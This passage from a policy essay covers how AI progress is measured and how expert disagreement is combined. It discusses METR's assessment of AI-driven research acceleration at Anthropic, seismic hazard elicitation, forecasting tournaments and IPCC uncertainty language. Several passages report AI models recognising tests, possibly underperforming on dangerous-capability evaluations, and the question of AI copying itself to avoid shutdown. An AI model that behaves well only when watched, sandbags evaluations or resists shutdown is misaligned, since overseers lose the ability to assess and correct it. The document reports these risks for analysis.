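Some critics doubt the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts AI scores with temperature, where each degree means the same increase in heat. A higher AI score usually shows that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may be a bigger or smaller advance than going from eight hours to sixteen. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the smooth trend is partly a product of the method. If METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more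 task will almost certainly continue the trend, and developers are deliberately training their models on similar tasks. These objections undermine precise claims about how fast ability is growing, but not the basic finding that models now finish work that earlier ones could not.

### What test scores can miss

Other tests reached their limits earlier. SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair software based on a real bug report. Anthropic's essay reports that scores rose from the low single digits to nearly 100% in two years. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research, scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. A saturated benchmark cannot register further progress, so a flat line on the chart may only mean that the test has become too easy.

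Bengio and colleagues found that models are recognising more often that they are in a test, and harder questions do not solve this problem. It matters most in tests of behaviour, which are meant to show what a model will do in ordinary use, because a model that behaves well only when tested will pass. A model might also score below its real ability in a test for dangerous skills.

METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to the news-summary site PulseAugur, METR found the risk low but was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken assessments of its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

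Even a perfect public test would miss models that companies have not released. Anthropic's essay adds that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Measuring that requires information from inside a company.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR did so in autumn 2026. If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, which would leave governments less time to respond to a warning.

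METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models free of charge. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's description of the access as "unprecedented". The access also covered test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

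The main published estimate of how the pace of AI development has changed uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

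Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that it may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Mowshowitz notes that counting recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An observer who counted only public models could still have attributed the change to a single jump when Mythos appeared.

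Epoch AI, the research group that created the original index, found that the best scores grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than the benchmarks can support.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Climate scientists face a similar problem when they divide observed warming between human and natural causes, but they publish their data and methods, so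 other teams can repeat the work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, but the redactions mean readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

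In an earlier document, its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which put the central estimate of the speed-up just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement was consistent with that number but suggested a wider margin below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

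Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, estimated how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If both used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Improving methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives these equal weight, tripling the rate of improvement takes about nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times, then suggests about ten because new improvements become harder to find. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

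That agreement is weak support, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In March 2026, the median respondent in a larger poll of 130 Anthropic researchers reported a fourfold gain in output, and the company expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic believes this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. So even people with full access to the company's records lack an agreed way to measure how much AI helps them.

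### Three public measurements

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published seven weeks before METR's assessment, proposes three measurements that every frontier lab could report: how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and how the lab divides its computing power.

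To measure how much of its research AI does, Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task meant doing most of it from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude did not yet do any of the measured work fully autonomously.

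The oversight figures for August cover more than a billion decisions by AI agents. An automatic monitor blocked about 0.002% of them before they took effect. A second system flags about 100,000 records of completed work each week for further checks and sends the 50 or so most serious to human reviewers.

Anthropic published figures on the use of computing power for one week in July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work used about 6% of the computing power that went to AI research and development, and research led by AI used about 12%. Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs less computing power than training does, so the 6% figure is a poor guide to the effort put into safety.

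All three measurements are useful, and a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to dismiss. But none of them measures how capable the models are or how fast they are improving, and METR had to use other data to estimate the speed-up. The computing figures are shares, which would stay the same if the company doubled its total computing. The monitoring figures cover only the actions that Anthropic's systems caught, so they don't show how many the systems missed. And because Claude models grade Claude's contribution, any bias in their grading would also bias the index.

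### Better access and better science

Rules on access to company data could close several of these gaps. Companies already know how much compute each training run used, how their unreleased models scored and what their monitoring systems detected. A regulator could require them to report this information in a standard form, and require Anthropic to hand over the evidence it redacted. Officials could keep the material confidential, which would address most of the concern that disclosure would help other developers.

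In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants legislation to provide for evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Their value to the public would depend on who chooses them and how much they may publish, since METR's staff saw much that they could not pass on.

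METR already knows how to build longer tests, so they mostly require money. Other gaps need better science. Nobody has a dependable way to stop models from recognising tests, or a unit of ability comparable to degrees for temperature. Researchers also cannot reliably predict from a test score how much harm a model will do once millions of people use it.

Full access would not have settled how fast Anthropic was accelerating, either. METR's staff had seen the redacted evidence and found much of it open to several interpretations. They estimated the figure at about two, but said they would not be surprised if it were nearer 1.3 or 3.

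## Turning expert disagreement into usable estimates

Where measurement leaves a wide range, as it did for METR's staff, regulators have to rely on experts' judgement, and they often need a single number. An engineer designing a nuclear power station must know how much shaking it should withstand, even if seismologists disagree. American nuclear regulators faced this problem in the 1980s, and their solution became one of the most detailed structured procedures for eliciting experts' judgements.

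### Two studies of the same earthquakes

Strong earthquakes are rare in the central and eastern United States, so seismologists have few records from which to estimate the danger. In the 1980s, two organizations carried out large studies to estimate it for the region's nuclear plants. One was Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the other was the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electricity companies fund. Both calculated how often shaking at a site would exceed a given strength. They needed experts to judge where and how often earthquakes of each size occur, and how quickly the shaking weakens with distance.

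Livermore's mean estimates were much higher than EPRI's, although the medians were closer. Experts within each study also differed widely, according to the NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*.

Both programs gave similar results when they ran on the same inputs, so the difference came from the inputs. EPRI assumed no earthquakes above magnitude 5 in the zone surrounding some sites. The model from one of Livermore's five ground-motion specialists, "expert 5", predicted far stronger shaking than the others, especially on rock. Critics of one set of federal design guidelines calculated that including expert 5 raised the average peak acceleration by about 25–40%.

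One high estimate can dominate a mean. Suppose four experts expect a given level of shaking once in 100,000 years and a fifth expects it once in 1,000 years. The mean frequency is about once in 4,800 years, which is about 20 times the estimate shared by four of the five, while the median is still once in 100,000 years.

The guidelines kept expert 5 partly because the higher figure was the more cautious choice while the dispute remained unresolved. That may have been sensible, but it was a decision about how cautious to be, and engineers received it as an estimate of shaking.

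### The range of defensible views

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then asked seven specialists, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, to recommend a better method. After four years, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) concluded in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that the differences between such studies were "procedural rather than technical". A National Academies review noted that the specialists who had done the conflicting work were competent but had produced their inputs in different ways.

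The committee's procedure aims to capture "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", which means the best estimate, the spread of likely values around it, and the extremes that someone could still defend on the evidence. It does not count votes, because a vote would give extra weight to a model that several experts were trained on and leave out a sound model that nobody on the panel favoured.

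The procedure also separates the roles that experts play. "Proponents" argue for their own models, while "integrators" must weigh every model impartially and take responsibility for the result. In the commonly used Level 3 version, the work runs roughly as follows:

1. At a first workshop, the integrators identify the questions that matter most to the result and the data that bear on them.
2. At a second, proponents present rival models and challenge each other.
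3. The integrators build a logic tree, a branching diagram in which each defensible model or value gets a weight. The calculation runs along every branch, so the output is a distribution of hazard estimates.
4. At a third workshop, they examine which branches drive the preliminary results and reconsider weak choices.
5. A peer-review panel, which has followed the study from the start, confirms in a letter that the integrators considered the relevant evidence without bias.

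The integrators must document all of this in enough detail for others to reproduce the calculation. Studies are done at one of four levels. The higher levels involve more people and cost more, but the NRC expects them to give regulators greater assurance that no defensible view is missing.

The procedure also includes a small initial study to check whether recent data or models would change the old result. Depending on the answer, the owner keeps the old study, revises one part of it or replaces it. After the Fukushima disaster, American nuclear plants re-evaluated their earthquake hazard, using Level 3 studies for the central analyses. Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan have also used the procedure.

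The resulting number may still be wrong. The relevant earthquakes may come thousands of years apart, so nobody can check the estimates against a long record, and the integrators still choose the weights. But a reader can see which judgement produced a high figure and ask why the integrators gave it that weight.

### Testing the experts first

In the "classical model", which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991, analysts first ask each expert "seed" questions to which the analysts know the answers but the expert does not. They then give the experts who did well more weight on the real questions.

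For each quantity, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These create four intervals, which over many questions should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares *pᵢ* and the shares actually observed *sᵢ*. The gap between them is

*D* = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*).

The calibration score *C* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a gap at least this large by chance. With *N* seed questions, it is approximately

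*C* = P(χ² ≥ 2*ND*),

where χ² follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score *I* measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat background distribution. An expert's weight, before the analyst scales the weights to add up to one, is

*w* = *C* × *I* if *C* ≥ α, and 0 otherwise.

The analyst can choose the cut-off α that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. The final distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

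Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. For the first, the truth falls in the four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, which gives a *C* of about 0.83. The second gives much narrower ranges, and the truth falls outside them six times, three on each side, which gives a *C* of about 0.002. Even if the second expert's answers are twice as informative, the first gets about 230 times the weight. A cut-off of 0.05 would exclude the second altogether, so precision adds to an expert's weight only if the expert is also well calibrated.

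Weighting experts by their accuracy depends on seed questions, which have known answers and must test the same skill as the real question. Past eruptions can supply such questions for volcanologists, but there are no past cases of human extinction or permanent loss of control over AI to ask about.

### The choice of average

An analyst with no scores to separate the experts still has to choose how to combine their answers. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 50%. The arithmetic mean is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 9.1%. To calculate the second figure, the analyst converts the probabilities to odds of 1/99 and 1, takes the square root of their product, which is about 0.1005, and converts that back to a probability by dividing 0.1005 by 1.1005.

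| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 50% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 9.1% |
| 1%, 1%, 50% | 17.3% | 1% | 4.5% |
| 0.0001%, 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.1% |

The choice of average can decide a policy. In the worked example about acting or waiting, a measure that cost 5 was worth taking if the probability of harm was above about 9%. The arithmetic mean clearly supports the measure, while the geometric mean of odds puts it near break-even.

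Each rule suits a different idea of why experts disagree. If one expert's model is right and each is equally likely to be the one, the laws of probability give the arithmetic mean. With the geometric mean of odds, the combined estimate moves by exactly the right amount when every expert learns the same new fact and agrees on how strongly it counts. But this rule gives great influence to any expert whose estimate is near zero, as the last row shows, and a single estimate of exactly zero forces the result to zero.

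*AIA Forecaster* (2025) compared the accuracy of means and medians on a benchmark of forecasting questions, using a score in which lower is better. Among members of the public, the median scored 0.145 and the mean 0.159. Among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, the scores were almost the same, at 0.111 and 0.112. These questions were about ordinary events that soon had answers. For a rare catastrophe, the median may discard the estimates that matter most, as it would have with expert 5. Regulators should ask for the individual answers and choose a rule for combining them before they see them.

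### Forecasts of AI progress

AI has provided an unusually large test of expert forecasting. Between June and October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams and were rewarded for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI progress that occurred.

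| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and specialists' was 0.60 million. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events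 or slow trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

Later forecasts of AI made the same error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026.

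Todd had done little better on this question, giving a 7% chance by the end of 2027. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September. Todd gives two reasons for such errors. In early 2025, it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a small step, though it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20% on a logarithmic scale.

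The review is informal, and Todd chose which forecasts to include. It also includes overestimates and some accurate forecasts. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue, $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, now looks too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Forecasters underestimated what AI systems could do more consistently than they did the effects on society, and estimates of risk depend on both.

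Long-range forecasts have also moved. AI researchers' median date for human-level AI was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one carried out in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers were responding to progress or following an old habit of placing such systems 15 to 25 years away. Surveys of different people cannot easily settle this, because differences in sample and wording can also change the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel therefore surveys the same people repeatedly and tracks how each person's views change.

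AI forecasting systems have not yet solved the problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that both keep underestimating AI. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

### Estimates of catastrophe

The 2022 tournament's organisers also hoped that discussion and prizes would lead specialists and superforecasters to agree on long-term estimates, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the groups did not. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, compared with about 0.4% for the median superforecaster.

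The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller, more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For eight weeks in spring 2023, eleven people worried about AI worked with eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the project's arguments had not caused the change.

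Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle. The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

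The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The worried group put the probability of a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Much of their dispute about the size of the risk was therefore also about timing. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

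Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar division. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that people could always switch off a misbehaving system and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Others saw future AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. Still, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The survey is better evidence of which beliefs go together than of how common each belief is, because only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and about ten respondents worked mainly on AI safety, most of them recruited from a single fellowship.

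A much larger exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked for separate estimates of 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it could cause over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

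The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming governments and companies added no new safeguards. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With "pragmatic" safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%.

These numbers are easy to misread, because the threshold of $100 billion is far below what most people mean by an existential catastrophe. In forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe much more strictly, in one case as 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Readers also cannot add the risks together, because the categories overlap and one event could belong to several of them. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for an overall probability.

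The experts' expected levels of harm clustered around the middle of the scale, but these averages hide sharp disagreement over the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks without past cases, such as AI systems that pursue unintended goals. Three rounds of discussion did not remove this disagreement. The panel may also lean towards concern, because people who volunteer for a study of AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and each expert rated only the risks in their own specialty. For a regulator, the spread of answers in the top category is more informative than the count of 18.

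### What near-term accuracy can show

If people who forecast the next few years well held similar views about 2100, regulators would have a reason to trust those views. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for this pattern in the tournament and found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. This result supports neither camp, but it does not show that forecasting skill is irrelevant, because the test used only 38 questions, many of them about subjects other than AI.

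Better short-term forecasts may do little to resolve the disagreement, as a rough calculation suggests. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is roughly the chance that very capable AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it leads to catastrophe if it does. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups put the chance of arrival at about 90%. To reach their overall estimates, the worried group must have put the chance of catastrophe after arrival at roughly 23%, and the sceptics at roughly 0.13%. If rapid progress convinced the sceptics that such AI was certain to arrive, their overall estimate would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

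Recent progress in AI should still affect the estimates. The sceptics expected centuries to pass between AI that outperforms people at most mental work and AI that displaces them, partly because they assumed that the world changes slowly. A forecaster who gave a 2% chance to an Olympiad result that happened has some reason to doubt that assumption for AI. Forecasts that underestimated capabilities are therefore good evidence against long timelines, but weaker evidence about what very capable systems will do.

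### Elicitation without known answers

Analysts can't apply Cooke's model directly to questions about AI catastrophe. They could use near-term AI forecasts as seed questions. Judging by the tournament's results, this would favour the AI specialists, but it would give them more influence over the catastrophe estimate because they were better at predicting test scores, which is a different question.

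A more promising method is to break the catastrophe into steps, as nuclear engineers have done since the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. For an AI-assisted biological attack, the steps might be how many people would attempt one, how much a model would help them, whether the weapon would work and how far it would spread. Experiments can partly measure how much a model would help, and experts can concentrate on the rest. Two people whose overall estimates differ by a factor of 100 may find that they disagree mainly about one step.

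*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why risk modelling is harder for AI than for a nuclear reactor. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail, but a general-purpose AI system may fail in ways that nobody has listed, and it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from experts for each step in a risk model. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, although researchers do not agree on what that is.

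Regulators also need estimates of how much a particular measure would reduce a risk. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts for such estimates, they described pragmatic safeguards in only one sentence to avoid steering the experts towards particular figures. They acknowledge that each expert may have imagined different policies. A regulator could instead describe one law and ask for the probability of harm with and without it, much as researchers have asked economists about growth under different AI scenarios.

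The seismic procedure may be the better model for AI because it doesn't require questions with known answers. Integrators could keep both the "tool" and the "agent" view as branches, require the proponents of each view to state what evidence would change the weight it receives, and publish the full range of results. Deciding which views are technically defensible would be harder than in seismology, because AI researchers share less theory and data. Whoever appointed the integrators would also have considerable power over the results.

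For some decisions, the integrators could leave open how much weight to give each expert, because every expert's estimate may be high enough to justify the measure. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration saw no reason for policy to differ depending on whether the chance that 60% of humanity would die was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high.

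## Periodic scientific assessments of climate change

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for 195 governments, much as the earthquake studies served plant owners and regulators who needed an answer. Many of these governments have a stake in what it concludes. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the panel in 1988. It does no research of its own, but every five to eight years hundreds of unpaid scientists review the published literature in three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of warming, and ways to cut emissions. The panel completed six assessments between 1990 and 2023 and is working on the seventh.

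### From outline to approved summary

Under the IPCC's rules of procedure (2013), each report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. They can keep a dispute out of the report by keeping the topic out of the outline. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws on observation of the panel's meetings from 2014 to 2022, describes governments opposing even the term "fossil fuel" in an outline. But an outline consists only of chapter titles and short bullet points, so the report's authors keep much of their freedom.

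Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and each working group's elected bureau chooses among them. The bureau must aim for a range of scientific views as well as a mix of regions, so scientists who disagree in print may have to write a chapter together. The IPCC recruits authors for their publications and then asks them to assess the same field, so they often act as both proponents and integrators, roles that the seismic procedure keeps apart.

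In the first draft, the authors must identify conflicting views with significant scientific support and give the arguments for each. Outside experts review this draft, and governments and experts review the next. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who check that the authors have considered every substantive comment and must make sure that the text reflects genuine controversies (InterAcademy Partnership, 2025). After the panel accepts a report, it publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so critics who fail to change the text can still show what they objected to and how the authors answered.

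Governments "accept" the full report as a balanced account without debating each sentence. They "approve" the much shorter Summary for Policymakers line by line, usually over a week, with the authors on the podium. If a few delegations object to a sentence, they meet the authors in an informal huddle. If many object, the chair sets up a contact group, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If neither group reaches agreement, governments can record the disagreement in a footnote or the minutes, or delete the sentence.

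The authors have some power in these meetings, because a change made without their consent would expose the panel to severe criticism. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the fifth assessment, recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice but kept it after the authors threatened to resign. The authors had less success with a graph of emissions by countries' income group and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, both of which governments fought over in 2014. Some authors complained that the result was a summary *by* policymakers rather than for them.

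A scientific disagreement can appear in the chapters but not in the summary. Someone who reads only the summary cannot tell whether the authors had no disagreement to report or the governments could not agree on how to report one.

### Calibrated language

IPCC authors describe uncertainty on two scales. "Confidence" has five levels, from very low to very high, and rises with the quality and quantity of the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement between studies (low, medium or high). "Likelihood" expresses a probability.

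| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Separate scales for confidence and likelihood let authors distinguish disputes about a number from disputes about the model behind it. If they trust their understanding of a process but not its exact strength, they can give a wide range with high confidence. If they doubt the understanding itself, they lower the confidence. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) reproduces part of the panel's guidance, which calls for high or very high confidence behind a stated likelihood. For a quantity that depends on poorly known processes, the guidance advises against giving even a confidence level. Reports are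 therefore less likely to put a number on dangers that scientists understand poorly.

The authors do not all use the scales in the same way. Kause and colleagues surveyed contributors to the sixth assessment cycle in 2018. Among physical scientists, 81% said they always or very frequently followed the guidance, compared with about half of the engineers, life scientists and social scientists, although only 16 physical scientists answered. When asked what probabilities a term such as "likely" covered, respondents gave wider ranges if the term came with medium confidence than if it came with high confidence, so they did not treat likelihood and confidence as fully separate.

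Members of the public interpret the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than intended. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, by the psychologist David Budescu (2016), summarises an experiment that found this in all 25 of its samples, which covered 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. "Very likely" means at least 90%, but the average reader took it to mean 62%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014).

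Some participants could consult the table of definitions, while others saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second group's estimates were closer to the intended meanings and differed less between languages. Budescu and colleagues then based new definitions on how people ordinarily use the words. In British and Australian samples, about 40% of readers' estimates agreed with the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Most estimates still fell outside the new ranges, which is a good argument for printing the number every time.

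The choice of words causes a further problem for rare dangers. Juanchich (2020) compared the panel's negative terms, such as "unlikely", with positive terms for the same probabilities, such as "a small probability". *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, later reported eight experiments with 4,150 people, in which readers perceived less scientific consensus behind a forecast when it used the negative terms. Scientists who all agree that an outcome has a 10% chance may therefore seem divided if they call it "unlikely".

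### Climate sensitivity from 1979 to 2021

In 1979, a group of scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated climate sensitivity for the US National Academy of Sciences. They relied mainly on two climate models, one of which gave about 2 °C and the other about 4 °C. They allowed half a degree for error at each end, which produced a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

| Assessment | Range (°C) | Best estimate (°C) |
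|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 | About 3 |
| IPCC first, 1990 | 1.5–4.5 | 2.5 |
| IPCC second, 1995 | 1.5–4.5 | 2.5 |
| IPCC third, 2001 | 1.5–4.5 | None |
| IPCC fourth, 2007 | 2–4.5 | 3 |
| IPCC fifth, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 | None |
| IPCC sixth, 2021 | 2.5–4 | 3 |

Estimates of how much the planet would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled hardly changed for four decades, but their meaning became more precise. Charney's group offered a rough margin of error, while later reports gave "likely" ranges, with at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. In 2013 the range widened again, because several new studies of the warming since the nineteenth century pointed to low values while other evidence did not. The 2013 report explained in a footnote that it could not give a best estimate because the lines of evidence disagreed.

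The range was hard to narrow partly because of the arithmetic. To a first approximation, climate sensitivity is

*S* = *F*/*λ*,

where *F* is the extra heat that doubled carbon dioxide traps, about 3.9 watts per square metre, and *λ* is the extra heat that the Earth sends to space for each degree it warms. If *λ* is 1.3, *S* is 3 °C. Raising *λ* by 0.4 lowers *S* to 2.3 °C, but reducing it by the same amount raises *S* to 4.3 °C. An even spread of error in *λ* therefore becomes a long upper tail in *S*. The largest unknown in *λ* was how clouds respond to warming, since they both reflect sunlight and trap heat.

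Three kinds of evidence eventually narrowed the range. Satellite observations and detailed simulations showed that low clouds over tropical oceans tend to thin as the water warms, which lets in more sunlight and makes very low sensitivities implausible. Researchers also found that the low estimates from recorded warming were misleading, because parts of the Pacific and the Southern Ocean had warmed slowly and temporarily held back some of the feedbacks that amplify warming. Finally, if the climate were extremely sensitive, the low carbon dioxide and large ice sheets of the last ice age should have made the Earth colder than it was.

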